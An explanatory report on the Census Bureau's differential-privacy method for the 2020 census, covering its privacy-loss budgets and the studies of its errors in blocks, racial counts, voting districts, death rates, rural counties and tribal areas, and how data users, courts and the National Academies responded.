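State populations determine each state's number of seats in the House of Representatives, and the Constitution requires an "actual Enumeration" for this purpose. *Census Bureau Releases Latest Privacy Protection Demonstration Data* (2021) repeats that the U.S. Census Bureau doesn't apply disclosure avoidance to these apportionment counts. The other two invariants concern buildings. The Bureau already shares the number of addresses in each block with local governments so they can correct its address list, and it treats the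 locations of prisons and nursing homes as public knowledge.

The Census Bureau did add noise to the number of people in those buildings and the number of occupied homes. In 2020, unlike in 2010, it added noise to the total populations of counties, cities and blocks.

An exact count has no limit on its privacy loss, so the guarantee doesn't cover what people can learn from it. *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census Demographic and Housing Characteristics File* (Cumings-Menon, Ashmead and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person known to live in a block where the tables show no nursing home. Anyone can conclude that this person doesn't live in one. This is harmless, but the Bureau still had reason to limit the number of exact counts. Extra ones weaken the guarantee and can make it impractical for the program to find whole numbers that satisfy every requirement.

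### How the Bureau set the budget

The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of senior Bureau officials, set the budget and approved how to divide it. The Bureau set accuracy targets and looked for the smallest budget that would meet them, whereas researchers usually start with a budget and ask how accurate the results can be.

The Bureau's main accuracy target came from the law on racial discrimination in voting, under which courts examine the racial make-up of voting districts. Nobody had drawn the new districts yet, so the Bureau tested accuracy in towns, reservations and similar areas. In areas with at least 500 people, it wanted the largest racial or ethnic group's published share of the population to be within 5 percentage points of its share in the confidential records at least 95% of the time.

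Staff ran the tests on 2010 records, since choosing settings by looking at the 2020 records would have revealed something about them. The team took each geographic level in turn and searched for the smallest budget that met the target while the other levels had no noise. It then raised the budgets together until the whole system met the target, at a total ρ of 1.095. Staff did compare the final 2020 output with the confidential records to check for serious errors, and found none that needed action. Abowd and colleagues concede that this check was not strictly consistent with formal privacy.

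The Bureau published test data with these settings in April 2021. Users asked for more accurate figures on race and ethnicity, towns, tribal areas and the share of homes occupied. On 8 June the committee raised the total to ρ = 2.63, with 2.56 for people and 0.07 for housing units. In *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (2021), the U.S. Census Bureau said it had turned down requests for nearly perfect block data because such data would have made the protection useless.

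The committee also approved a very different division of the budget. The noise columns in the table below show standard deviations calculated from the final shares with the formula above.

| Level | Share of the budget for people, April 2021 | Final share | Noise in total population | Noise in each of the 2,016 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 5% | 3% | none | 4.4 |
| State | 15% | 35% | 1.1 (tribal and other branches only) | 4.5 |
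| County | 8% | 11% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Tract | 5% | 17% | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Custom block group | 17% | 31% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Block | 51% | 4% | 89 | 3.2 |

The noise in a single cell is about as large for the whole country as for a census tract. An error of four or five people is negligible in a national figure, but it could double a small group's count in one tract or reduce it to zero.

The budget for blocks fell from a ρ of 0.53 in the April settings to 0.10 in the final ones, even though the total budget more than doubled. This made the direct measurement of a block's population almost useless, since the noise had a standard deviation of 89 and the average block has 56 people. Adding up the block's noisy cells would be even less accurate. Fitting made the published block populations far more accurate, with an average error of about five people in tests on 2010 data. The populations of the blocks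 in a custom block group must add up to the group's population, and if the group has nobody in a certain cell, the program can't put anyone in that cell in any of the blocks.

### What the budget guarantees

The Bureau announced a redistricting budget of ε = 19.61, the sum of 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units. These values assume a δ of 10⁻¹⁰. Converting the combined ρ of 2.63, rather than adding the two ε values, gives an ε of about 18. Both figures are near the top of the 1 to 20 range that Near and Darais found in many real deployments. At ε = 17.14, the probability of a given result could differ by a factor of almost 28 million depending on what one person's record contained. According to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), an independent review, it is hard to know how much protection such high values provide in practice.

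The guarantee is stronger for some facts than for others, because the full budget applies only when an attacker is trying to learn everything on a record. Suppose the attacker knows everything about a person except which block of a custom block group they live in. Moving the person to another block in that group changes only the block measurements, so the relevant ρ is 0.10, which corresponds to an ε of about 3.2. If the attacker knows everything except the person's race, only the counts that involve race matter. Their shares of the budget add up to a ρ of about 1.0, which corresponds to an ε of about 10.7.

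The mathematical guarantee for race is therefore weak. The Bureau's simulated attack failed on the most exposed people, which is better evidence of protection, but it tested only one kind of attack, while the guarantee covers every kind, including ones nobody has thought of.

### The second set of tables

The redistricting data were only the first release. In May 2023 the Bureau published the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File, which adds sex, age in single years, family relationships and home ownership. The histogram for people grew from 2,016 cells per area to 1,227,744, and a separate one for households had 1,578,528. The Bureau used the same algorithm with a modified spine that brought school districts closer, and required the new tables to agree with the redistricting data. (Tables for detailed ethnic groups and individual tribes used other methods, with more detail for larger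 groups.)

The committee again set the budget after rounds of test data and comments. Cumings-Menon and colleagues report that most of the feedback was about data quality and less was about confidentiality. The final budgets were much larger than before.

| Release | ρ |
|---|---|
| Redistricting data, people | 2.56 |
| Redistricting data, housing units | 0.07 |
| Demographic and Housing Characteristics File, people | 4.96 |
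| Demographic and Housing Characteristics File, households | 7.70 |
| Total | 15.29 |

At the same δ of 10⁻¹⁰, the total converts to an ε of about 53, which matches the National Academies' combined figure. An ε this large guarantees an individual almost no privacy in the worst case. It grew because the Bureau had committed to publishing detailed tables for millions of small areas and then kept raising the privacy-loss budget until users could work with them. A publisher releasing fewer tables could offer a much stronger guarantee with the same amount of noise in each count.

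The Bureau used a further ρ = 0.7 of the privacy budget to report how accurate the 2023 tables were. It measured their errors by comparing the published figures with the confidential ones. Because an exact average error would reveal a little about the confidential records, the Bureau added noise to the error statistics too.

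## How large were the errors for small places and small populations?

The noise barely changed the figures for counties and cities but greatly changed the figures for blocks. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2024) put the error in total population at 0.31% for counties of fewer than 1,000 people and 24.79% for urban blocks. Whether errors of that size did harm depends on how people used the figures.

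Because the true 2020 counts are confidential, outside researchers have mostly used demonstration data, which the Census Bureau produced by applying successive versions of the TopDown Algorithm to the 2010 census. Users could then compare the results with the existing 2010 tables. The Bureau raised the privacy-loss budget several times after releasing the first file in October 2019, so findings from the early files apply to settings it later dropped. The 2010 tables are also an imperfect baseline for race, because swapping had altered those figures.

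### Measuring error without the true counts

*Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023) estimates the errors in racial counts without access to the confidential records. It uses the noisy measurements, whose errors average zero and have a known variance.

Suppose they want to know how far the finished tables are from the truth on the number of Asian residents in a block. They can't see the truth, but they can subtract the noisy measurement from the finished count. The result is the error in the finished count minus the noise. If those two are independent, the squares of the differences, averaged over many blocks, equal the mean squared error of the finished counts plus the variance of the noise. So

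mean squared error = average of (finished count − noisy count)² − noise variance

If the average squared difference were 109 and the noise variance 100, the finished tables would have a mean squared error of 9, or a typical error of three people.

The two errors are not independent within a single run of the program, because the program makes the finished tables from the noisy measurements. Kenny and colleagues therefore needed data from two runs, which the Bureau happened to have released. In August 2021 it released finished tables from one run, whose noisy measurements it deleted. In April 2023 it released both finished tables and noisy measurements from a second run with the same settings. The researchers compared the 2021 tables with the 2023 measurements. They could also compare the swapped 2010 tables with those measurements, because the swapping was independent of both runs.

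This method gives averages over thousands of areas, so it can't be used to find the error in a particular town's figure. The estimates are rough because they come from subtracting one large number from another. Four of the 40 estimates for TopDown and three of the 40 for swapping came out negative, which is impossible for a squared error, so the researchers set them to zero.

### Errors in blocks

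Kenny and colleagues could measure the error in total population directly, because the 2010 tables give the exact population count for every block. They compared this error with the Bureau's own estimates of its counting errors.

| Source of error in a block's total population | Average size |
|---|---|
| TopDown Algorithm, finished tables | 4.9 people |
| Noisy measurements, before post-processing | 39.1 people |
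| Coverage error (people missed or wrongly included) | 5.5 people |
| Other non-sampling error (such as data-entry mistakes and misplaced homes) | 1.5 people |
| Swapping | 0 |

The median populated block has 23 residents, and a quarter of populated blocks have eight or fewer. An error of 4.9 people is therefore large for most blocks.

Kenny and colleagues calculate that the TopDown Algorithm raised the variance of block populations by about 75%, from 32.5 (1.5² + 5.5²) to about 56.5 after adding 4.9². This figure is rough because it treats average errors as standard deviations. It also averages over blocks of very different sizes. Coverage error grows with population, from 0.4 people in blocks with one to nine residents to 14.5 in blocks with more than 1,000, while privacy error stays about the same. The noise therefore accounts for most of the error in the smallest blocks and little of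 it in the largest.

Ruling out negative counts created a bias that added two or three people to small blocks on average. Official block groups and voting precincts show the same pattern, and those whose residents were 30% to 70% non-White lost one to three people on average. A loss of that size is trivial in a precinct of 1,200, but two or three extra people is a large error in a block of eight.

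Much of the error would recur if the Bureau ran the program again. Errors in total population had a correlation between the two runs of 0.45 for blocks and 0.57 for towns and cities, but almost none for census tracts, which the program measures more directly. The highest correlation, 0.63, was for the number of adults in towns and cities. Kenny and colleagues square this and conclude that around 40% of the variance is systematic, which seems too low. If each error consists of a fixed part and a fresh random part, the correlation itself is the systematic share of the variance, which would make it about 60%. Telling a town with a bad figure that the noise averages zero would therefore be misleading.

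### Racial groups

Kenny and colleagues found that the TopDown Algorithm and swapping produced similar errors in counts of racial and ethnic groups, typically about three people per block. The median block has only 23 people, so an error of this size is often as large as the group being counted, and it can be larger than the smallest groups.

This complicates the case against the 2020 method. Many users had treated the 2010 figures for race as the truth. Kenny and colleagues warn that anyone who has analysed small areas with census data since 1990 may have worked with more noise than they realised. Their comparison shows that neither method is clearly better, but it is too imprecise to show that the two are equally accurate. It also doesn't apply to total population, where swapping caused no error.

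### Impossible results

Some figures were impossible because the Bureau added noise separately to counts of people and counts of occupied homes, without requiring the two to agree. For example, a block where three people live alone in three houses might be reported as having three households but only two residents. Over larger areas, the same mismatch distorts average household size. Jill Kaneff, a regional planner in northern Virginia, found that the redistricting data made households look too small. Data users brought this and other analyses to a June 2022 workshop, which the National Academies recorded in *2020 Census Data Products* (2023).

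*Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025), a study of people who use privacy-protected data about Wikipedia, cites two New York Times pieces about noise in the census. The first, "Changes to the Census Could Make Small Towns Disappear", appeared in February 2020, when the Bureau had released only its first demonstration file. The second, from April 2022, was about the real 2020 tables and said they suggested "That People Live Underwater".

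Absurd figures like these affected the noise's reputation more than they helped anyone understand it. A block with more households than people has an obvious error, but its figures may be no less accurate than those of the plausible-looking block next door. The Bureau's handbook recommended using areas of at least 450 people, and most of the absurdities disappear at that size. But some users needed data for smaller areas. Road planning in Northern Virginia uses 1,416 small traffic zones, 503 of which have fewer than 450 residents. Planners in Prince William County stopped using blocks and built their 2020 estimates from census tracts instead.

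### Voting districts

The heaviest early criticism concerned redistricting. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, used demonstration data from April 2021, mainly a file with an ε of 12.2. They simulated thousands of realistic maps using the noisy counts, then checked them against the original 2010 counts. Of 10,000 congressional maps of Pennsylvania whose districts were within 0.1% of equal population in the noisy data, 9,915 exceeded that limit in the original data.

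The average precinct gained or lost 18 people, about 1% of its population. These errors weren't random, so they didn't cancel out across a district as much as random errors would. Racially mixed precincts and moderately Democratic precincts tended to lose people, while racially uniform precincts tended to gain them. In two congressional districts in and around Philadelphia, the population was off by an average of 2,151 people.

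The results were worse for smaller districts. The researchers re-examined a voting-rights case about the school board in East Ramapo, New York, by drawing 10,000 maps with nine seats each. In 6,774 of the maps, the original data showed two districts in which most registered voters were Black or Hispanic. In 56% of those 6,774 maps, the noisy data showed only one. New York doesn't record voters' race, so the researchers had to infer it from names, addresses and block data. Cianfarani and Cohen point out that the result therefore depends on how the noise affected that inference as well as on the noise itself.

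Kenny and colleagues concluded that the noise made it impossible to follow the equal-population rule as courts then interpreted it. They repeated the analysis after the Bureau released data with its final settings in August 2021. The errors in congressional districts were much smaller, but the bias in precincts remained at about half its former size. They attributed the remaining bias to the Bureau's choice of which areas to measure directly, which excludes precincts.

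Cianfarani and Cohen tested whether the claim of impossibility held under the final settings. State legislative districts can differ more in population than congressional districts. Courts ordinarily accept a gap of up to 10% between the largest and smallest districts, roughly the same as keeping every district within 5% of the average. For each of 93 state legislative chambers, Cianfarani and Cohen drew 100,000 maps that met this limit in the noisy data. In half of the chambers, at least 40% of the maps exceeded the limit in the original data.

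Tiny errors in district populations were enough to put many maps over the limit. In the Louisiana senate, the noise in a district's population had a standard deviation of only 0.08% of the average district's population. If district sizes are spread evenly across the permitted range, noise of that size pushes any one district over the limit about 0.6% of the time. A map breaks the limit if any of its 39 districts does, so about 22% of maps should break it. Cianfarani and Cohen observed 23.4%.

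One remedy is to stay slightly further from the limit. When computers drew maps with a limit of 4.5% instead of 5%, more than half of the chambers had no maps that broke the real limit. With a limit of 4%, 90% of chambers had none. So compliance was not very difficult, at least for state legislatures. Computer-drawn maps differ from those that politicians draw, but the errors in real districts were small too. In the districts that states adopted after the 2010 census, the largest relative error was 2.14%, or 301 people, in a Rhode Island House seat.

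Counting majority-Black districts was harder. Among Georgia House maps drawn without regard to race, 9% had a different number of such districts in the noisy data than in the 2010 tables. This rose to 66% when the computer tried to create as many majority-Black districts as possible, as plaintiffs in voting-rights cases do. Those maps contain many districts with a bare majority, so a small error can change whether a district counts as majority-Black. Swapping also accounts for some of the disagreement. Districts with larger majorities are again less affected. The slimmest Black majority in any of the plaintiffs' maps in *Allen v. Milligan*, a 2023 Supreme Court case, was 256 people, which is more than the largest error in the Georgia maps, 196.

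Congressional districts are a special case because many states make their populations equal to within one person, which nobody can do reliably with noisy counts. *Census TopDown* (2022) argues persuasively that the census was never accurate enough to justify such precision. Cianfarani and Cohen looked at congressional districts that deviated from equal size by an average of 613 people in the 2000 census. By 2010, births, deaths and moves had raised the average deviation to 137,974.

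### Death rates

Health researchers calculate a death rate by dividing the number of deaths by a census population. The number of deaths comes from death certificates and has no privacy noise. If noise in the census makes a group look smaller than it is, its death rate looks too high.

In *How differential privacy will affect our understanding of health disparities* (2020), Santos-Lozada, Howard and Verdery calculated each county's 2010 death rates twice, once with the original populations and once with the noisy ones from the first demonstration file. The rates changed most in less urban areas, and more for Black and Hispanic residents than for White residents. Some rates differed by more than 10%, according to Route Fifty's *Researchers raise concerns with differential privacy use on census data* (2020).

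A few death rates changed far more. *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor* gives the example of McCulloch County, Texas, where the rate for Black residents was 24% lower with the original population than with the noisy one, so the noise made the rate look 32% higher than it was. In Clarke County, Virginia, the noise made the rate for Hispanic residents look about 18% lower. The rates for White residents of both counties hardly changed. Anyone using the noisy populations to compare death rates between groups in those counties would have drawn false conclusions.

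A later study of COVID-19 deaths by county, which used the May 2020 demonstration file, also found larger errors for non-White groups. Li, Coull and colleagues (2023) point out that it reported only the size of the errors and not their direction, so it can't show whether the noise tended to exaggerate or hide differences between groups. Their own paper, *Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping*, studied deaths before the age of 65 in the census tracts of Massachusetts and Georgia.

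Li and colleagues compared the files from October 2019, May 2020 and August 2022. In Georgia, where 30.5% of residents were Black, even the early files caused little error. In Massachusetts, where 6.6% were Black, the early files undercounted Black residents in many tracts and so overstated their death rates. The statewide gap between Black and White residents hardly changed, however. After adjusting for poverty, premature deaths were 16% more common among Black residents than White residents with the original populations, and 16% or 17% more common with each of the noisy versions.

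They also simulated a rarer cause of death and found that the noise mattered less. When a tract has only a few deaths, chance alone makes the local rate unreliable, so an error in the population count makes little difference.

### Rural counties and American Indians

At the 2022 workshop, most speakers presented results from a file the Bureau had released that March. According to *Reconstruction of age distributions from differentially private census data*, the file's privacy budget for data on people was equivalent to an ε of 29.2, compared with 4.0 in the May 2020 file. Li and colleagues report that the Bureau later found a coding error in the March file that had given some parts of the program the wrong settings. The exact percentages below may therefore not hold for the final tables.

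Tom Mueller, a rural demographer at the University of Oklahoma, compared counties on a nine-point scale from most urban to most rural. Total populations and counts of White residents were fairly accurate everywhere. Counts of Black, Hispanic and American Indian residents were less accurate in more rural counties, and in 70% of the most rural counties the count of Black residents was off by 10%. Some of these counties are mostly Black, Hispanic or American Indian, so the errors affected local majorities as well as small minorities.

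Carolyn Liebler, a sociologist at the University of Minnesota, found a county where the noisy file had 47% fewer American Indians than the original tables. Even in counties with at least 2,000 American Indians, many counts of American Indian women by age group were off by more than 15%, and the errors ranged from −65% to +52%. One county had 14 births to American Indian women aged 18 and 19. The original table had 155 women of that age and the noisy one had 139, which raised the birth rate from 90 per 1,000 to 101. For women in their twenties, the rate rose only from 53.1 to 53.6. On tribal lands, too, percentage errors were larger where fewer people lived.

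A single tract in Virginia shows how quickly the figures fall apart as the groups get smaller.

| Households in the tract | Original 2010 table | Demonstration data |
|---|---|---|
| All households | 1,002 | 1,003 |
| Homeowners | 875 | 867 |
| Hispanic households | 37 | 53 |
| Hispanic homeowners | 28 | 22 |
| Hispanic renters | 9 | 31 |
| Share of Hispanic households that own their home | 75.7% | 41.5% |

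No count is off by more than 22, and the total is almost exact. But a housing official would conclude from one table that most Hispanic families there own their homes, and from the other that most rent.

The noise barely changed the counts for large minority communities. Across 15 tracts in and around Manhattan's Chinatown, the original tables had 48,009 Asian residents and the noisy ones had 48,070. Both showed a 15% decline since 2000. In one tract in Buffalo, the number of older Asian residents had grown from nine to 20 over the same period, but the noisy file had 15, which cut the growth rate from 122% to 67%. A group's counts were more accurate when the table included more of its members, whatever its share of the national population.

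### What a larger budget fixed

Several researchers ran the same test on an earlier and a later file. The budgets in this table cover different sets of statistics, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Measure | Earlier file | Later file |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error in a congressional district's population (Kenny and colleagues) | 2,164 people (April 2021, ε = 12.2) | 319 people (August 2021, ε = 19.61) |
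| Error for the outskirts of Corvallis, Oregon, population 3,012 (National Academies) | 176 people (May 2020, ε = 4.0) | 3 people (March 2022, ε = 29.2) |
| Bias in the estimated Black–White gap in early deaths, Massachusetts simulation (Li and colleagues) | 3.9% (October 2019, ε = 6.0) | 0.2% (August 2022, ε = 46.24) |

The improvements are so large that the early studies are a poor guide to the tables the Bureau eventually published. Santos-Lozada and his colleagues were right about the file they had, and their findings probably helped persuade the Bureau to change it. But those findings don't show that the final tables distort county death rates to a similar degree.

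The improvement came partly from a change in method and partly from a larger privacy budget. The files from October 2019 and May 2020 had the same budget, but for the second the Bureau fitted the counts in several stages instead of all at once. Between the two files, the bias that Li and colleagues measured in Massachusetts fell from 3.9% to 2.6% without weakening privacy. That was about a third of the total improvement, and the rest came with the August 2022 settings, which had a much larger budget.

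### Noise compared with older errors

The census would contain errors even without added noise. In 2020 the Bureau missed an estimated 3.30% of Black residents and 4.99% of Hispanic residents, and overcounted White residents by 0.66%. In a city with 50,000 Black residents, an undercount at the national rate would miss 1,650 of them, far more than the noise would add or remove. In a block with ten Black residents, the same rate would miss a third of a person on average, while the typical error from noise is about three people.

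*Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy* (Steed, Liu and colleagues, 2022) makes this kind of comparison for Title I, a federal programme that gives school districts extra funds for children from poor families. In the simplified version of the formula in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018), a district receives a set amount for each eligible child, so any error in the count causes an error in its funding.

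The counts of poor children are estimates with substantial error. Steed and colleagues simulated that error, then added noise from a possible differentially private method, and compared how much funding each misallocated. The noise added only slightly to the existing misallocations, which were much larger and fell particularly on marginalised groups.

Suppose a district has 500 eligible children and receives $1,000 for each, and the estimate of their number has a standard error of 100. Its funding is then typically off by $100,000. Independent noise with a standard deviation of five children would typically shift funding by $5,000 on its own, but it raises the total error only to about $100,125, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

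Cui, Gong and colleagues objected in *Technical Comment on "Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy"* that Steed and colleagues had used an inconsistent probability model to estimate the losses from data error. In *Response to comment on Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy* (2023), Steed and colleagues called the proposed alternative a valuable improvement and explained that they had drawn simulated values around the published estimates because they had no access to the true number of poor children. The dollar amounts are therefore uncertain, but a correction would have to be very large to reverse the ranking.

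The comparison is a good answer to people who blamed the noise for unfair school funding, but a weaker one to Mueller and Liebler. Many rural researchers had stopped using the American Community Survey, which is more detailed than the census, because its margins of error were so wide in small counties. They relied on the census to avoid errors of that kind, since it tried to count everyone, so for them the noise was not a small addition to a large existing error.

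The final tables were accurate enough for state legislative districts, total city and county populations, and comparisons of death rates between large groups across a state. They were not accurate enough for single blocks, and they were probably still unreliable for small groups divided further by age or housing within one tract or rural county. The noise made the total population figures less accurate than in 2010, when they had been exact. The 2010 race figures for small areas may have been just as inaccurate as those from 2020, but users had no way to check.

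## How did data users, tribes, courts and politicians receive the errors?

People objected to the 2020 noise for four main reasons. Some said the figures were wrong. Others said the Bureau had made the decision without them, or that nobody could tell them how far to trust a number. Politicians said the noise had changed how seats in Congress were divided among the states. The first three objections were at least partly right, but the fourth was false.

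### State demographers and local planners

The trouble started in July 2018, when the Bureau published a notice asking the public which census tables they used and why. Officials wanted to know where accuracy mattered most so they could add less noise there. The notice didn't explain this and warned only that the Bureau might publish less detail. It asked for replies on a spreadsheet that people found hard to use, according to the National Academies. Many data users answered that they needed all of the tables. Some didn't know that the Bureau had been altering its data since 1990, and thought it was about to start.

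The best-organised critics were state demographers who work with the Bureau through the Federal-State Cooperative for Population Estimates. In 2020 their steering committee asked the Bureau to remove the impossible figures from its demonstration files before it settled on a method. The committee correctly traced the problem to the program's separate handling of people and housing, and proposed that the Bureau publish exact counts of occupied homes and put at least one person in each. The Bureau rejected the proposal, and the extra rules would have been hard to add to a program that already had trouble meeting its existing ones.

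The redistricting data released in August 2021 still contained the impossible figures. The Bureau advised users to combine blocks, and to roughly estimate the error by comparing its latest demonstration file with the old 2010 tables. At least two companies offered customers versions of the official file with the odd figures smoothed out, which made the data more plausible but not necessarily more accurate.

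Combining neighbouring blocks was good advice for data users who could do it, because the errors partly cancel. But the council of a town with 200 residents needs a figure for that town alone, so it can't combine its data with the next town's.

The Bureau did change a good deal in response to complaints, as the National Academies' account shows.

| Complaint | What the Bureau did | What remained |
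|---|---|---|
| The first demonstration file had large errors | Raised ε for the redistricting data from 6 to 19.61 and changed the type of noise | Odd figures for small areas and small groups |
| Towns and tribal areas had larger errors than counties and tracts | Redesigned the geographic spine | Larger errors in small areas off the spine |
| Some blocks had occupied homes but no residents | Advised users to combine blocks | The same figures in the official file |
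| Tables linking people to their homes were unreliable | Began work on a separate program for them | Plans for these tables covered only the nation and states |
| Users couldn't judge the method in advance | Published a series of demonstration files and invited comments | Deadlines too short for users with few staff |
| Users had no margins of error | Released the noisy measurements and began work on margins of error | Files too complex for most users |

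In 2022 the steering committee wrote again to complain about delays, odd figures, possible bias against some kinds of area and a lack of guidance on explaining the errors to others. It also asked for an independent review of how the Bureau had reached its decision. The Bureau's director, Robert Santos, replied that he was seriously considering one.

### Tribal governments

The National Congress of American Indians and the Alaska Federation of Natives asked the Bureau to include disclosure avoidance in its formal consultations with tribes. Tribal governments, like small towns, rely on the census for counts of small populations. Some reservations have fewer than 100 residents, too few for the American Community Survey to give useful figures, so the census may be their only reliable count.

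In December 2019 data users met to compare the first demonstration file with the published 2010 tables. They found much larger errors in areas that don't fit within the Bureau's hierarchy of counties and tracts, such as the almost 40% of reservations that cross a county boundary. The National Academies concluded that the Bureau hadn't fully recognised this problem until the meeting. The Bureau then gave tribal areas their own branch of the hierarchy.

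For tables on individual tribes and Alaska Native villages, the Bureau wrote a different program that fixes the margin of error for each figure in advance. In 2010 a group needed at least 100 people in an area to get its own tables. In 2020 it needed only 22, so small tribes were more likely to appear. But a group that qualified in 2010 could have up to 61 tables for a single census tract, while in 2020 it got two, one for total population and one for sex and age. These came out in September 2023, more than three years after the census, and the Bureau planned two more on households.

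### Civil-rights groups

Civil-rights groups needed accurate counts of minorities for voting-rights cases, but they also had good reason to care about confidentiality. The historians William Seltzer and Margo Anderson documented that the US government used census data to help intern Americans of Japanese ancestry during the Second World War. After the 2000 census, the Bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security special tables on Arab Americans. Noise does little to prevent this kind of misuse, because tables that hide one person's answers still show which neighbourhoods a large group lives in.

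The Bureau briefed civil-rights advocates at their request and had also set its main accuracy target with voting-rights law in mind. Most privacy advocates stayed silent rather than defend the noise in public. According to danah boyd, who studies technology and society at Cornell University, and Jayshree Sarathy, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, the advocates kept quiet because they knew how much minority communities depend on good data and because the leading experts on differential privacy had not endorsed the system.

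### The campaign for the noisy measurements

Those experts were the Bureau's natural allies, but they also had doubts. The privacy-loss budget, ε, was much larger than most of them had expected. A paid expert witness in a lawsuit against the Bureau told reporters that the inventors of differential privacy considered an ε that high pointless. The experts trusted the method of adding noise, but without the noisy measurements they couldn't tell how much bias the later fitting had introduced.

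In 2021 Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, wrote to the Bureau with the election lawyer Ruth Greenwood and the political scientist Gary King to ask for these files. The idea alarmed some redistricting lawyers. States draw districts assuming there is one true set of numbers, and a second official set that included negative populations could confuse the process.

The files also raised a privacy concern because they included detailed counts that the Bureau had made only to improve the published tables and had never planned to release. In theory, releasing these counts couldn't weaken the privacy guarantee, but the concern was reasonable because a guarantee with such a large privacy budget rules out very little.

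McCartan, Simko and Imai (2023), in *Making Differential Privacy Work for Census Data Users*, describe how dozens of researchers and data users pressed for the measurement files in an open letter, which was followed by a freedom-of-information request and then a lawsuit, *Phillips v. Census Bureau*. The Bureau released the measurements behind its 2010 demonstration data in April 2023. It released those behind the 2020 redistricting data two months later, almost two years after the states received the finished tables.

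The Bureau's chief scientist told a court that the files in their original format would be "practically unusable" to anyone who didn't know the program's code in detail. McCartan and colleagues had to take the meaning of each variable from undocumented code and run experiments to find out the order of the numbers.

The files are also hard to use because they contain several answers to the same question. In an example from McCartan and colleagues, one set of noisy counts for an area shows 204 Hispanic children and 1,812 Hispanic adults, for a total of 2,016. Other sets for the same area, such as race by ethnicity, give different totals because each has its own noise. The best estimate is an average that gives more weight to the more precise answers. Suppose the total of 2,016 has a variance of 12, and a second answer, 2,008, has a variance of 4. The second should get three times the weight,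 which gives an estimate of 2,010 with a variance of 3.

McCartan and colleagues asked the Bureau to do this work itself and publish one figure, with a margin of error, for each statistic, as it does for the American Community Survey. This would have helped more people than the raw files did. Even experts found the noisy measurements too noisy to use alone, especially for Hispanic and multiracial residents.

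Most users only wanted to know whether a figure was good enough for their purpose. Vink, a New York State demographer, made a simple test from error statistics that the Bureau had published for its demonstration files. A figure passed if its average error was below 10%. By this test, the August 2022 file was far better than the first file from 2019, but age data for small places were still unreliable. The Bureau could have published a similar guide with the first tables.

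### What users thought they were getting

boyd and Sarathy argue that the two sides disagreed about what census data are. boyd spent four years observing the people who make and use the census, and interviewed 47 of them about this dispute. Sarathy helps develop open-source software for differential privacy. Neither is a complete outsider, since the Bureau gave boyd access to its internal work and partly funded Sarathy.

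The Bureau's statisticians had always thought of a published count as an estimate. Before publishing it, they had filled in missing households and swapped records between places. Most users knew that the census missed some people but assumed the Bureau published everyone else's answers as it had received them. In boyd and Sarathy's view, the noise revealed an uncertainty that had always existed.

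The demonstration files exposed this disagreement because the Bureau could compare them with the confidential 2010 records, while users could compare them only with the swapped tables. Suppose a block had nine Asian residents, swapping changed the published figure to 12, and the demonstration file showed eight. The Bureau would find an error of one, while users would find an error of four.

Bureau officials were surprised that people got angrier when told the old tables weren't the truth. Users felt tricked because the Bureau was defending its new method by pointing to flaws in data it had told them to trust. Researchers also argued about the old tables. When Kenny and colleagues reported in 2021 that the noise would harm redistricting, other Harvard researchers objected that Kenny's team had treated the swapped tables as the truth.

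boyd and Sarathy make a similar point about the format of the data. The Bureau's insistence on artificial records suited its software, but it also avoided negative or fractional populations, which officials feared would upset the public and the courts. This requirement caused most of the problems that users found in the demonstration files. The Bureau had made the data less accurate to keep up the appearance of a simple count.

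"Differential Perspectives" (boyd and Sarathy, 2022) calls the shared belief in a neutral, objective census a "statistical imaginary". It concludes that better software and clearer explanations won't restore trust unless the Census Bureau and its users accept that census data always contain uncertainty.

This explains the quarrel over race figures well, because swapping had distorted those figures for decades and nobody outside the Bureau knew by how much. It is less convincing on total population, which swapping had left unchanged. Users who compared a town's noisy total with its 2010 total were correctly measuring the error from the new method. The 2010 total had other errors, but the noise was an additional one that the Bureau introduced deliberately.

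### The National Academies' judgement

Many complaints about the Bureau's conduct had little to do with what people thought a census count was. The National Academies took up these complaints in their 2023 review. The panel supported the aim of protecting people better and did not reject differential privacy in general. It criticized the Bureau for adopting a complicated new method very late, without testing it in a census or preparing a backup, and for continuing when serious problems appeared.

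The most obvious result was delay. The Bureau had released its main detailed tables by August 2011 after the 2010 census, but did not release the equivalent tables from the 2020 census until May 2023. The pandemic had held up earlier 2020 census releases, but the panel blamed this delay mainly on the new method. It also doubted that such a large privacy-loss budget gave people much protection. If the panel is right, the change made the data later and less accurate without protecting privacy much. The Bureau's simulated attacks are some evidence to the contrary, but the panel also criticised the Bureau for not yet having published them in full.

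The panel was especially critical of how the Bureau handled its figures on the quality of the count. In October 2022 the Bureau published data for each county and tract on the households that hadn't answered the census themselves. The data gave the percentages that census takers had counted through a household member, through someone else such as a neighbour, and through government records. These should add up to roughly 100, but the Bureau had protected them with an ε of only 3, and in many tracts the total was far from 100.

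The Bureau had kept ε low because outside scientific advisers told it not to use any of its privacy-loss budget on such figures for areas smaller than a state. The panel replied that the Bureau had never convincingly explained how anyone could use the figures to identify a person. Because ε was low, the figures were too noisy for local officials to judge how far to trust their own count.

For 2030 the panel recommended exact population totals for every state, county, town, school district and tribal area, however small. This would satisfy the users with the strongest complaint, those whose town or reservation had no larger unit to use instead. But each extra exact count weakens the privacy guarantee, and the panel admitted that nobody knew how much the existing ones had weakened it. Still, a town's total reveals much less than the detailed block tables that the Bureau's staff had attacked,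 so the exchange seems reasonable in most places.

The panel also looked at the United Kingdom, where statisticians had tried a similar top-down method on death records and found serious bias. For their 2021 census, they chose a mixture of swapping, suppression and small random changes to the tables. However, the UK had an easier problem. It publishes census tables only for areas of at least 100 people, and the median population of England's 309 local authorities is about 143,000. The United States has more than 40,000 local governments, and many of them are tiny.

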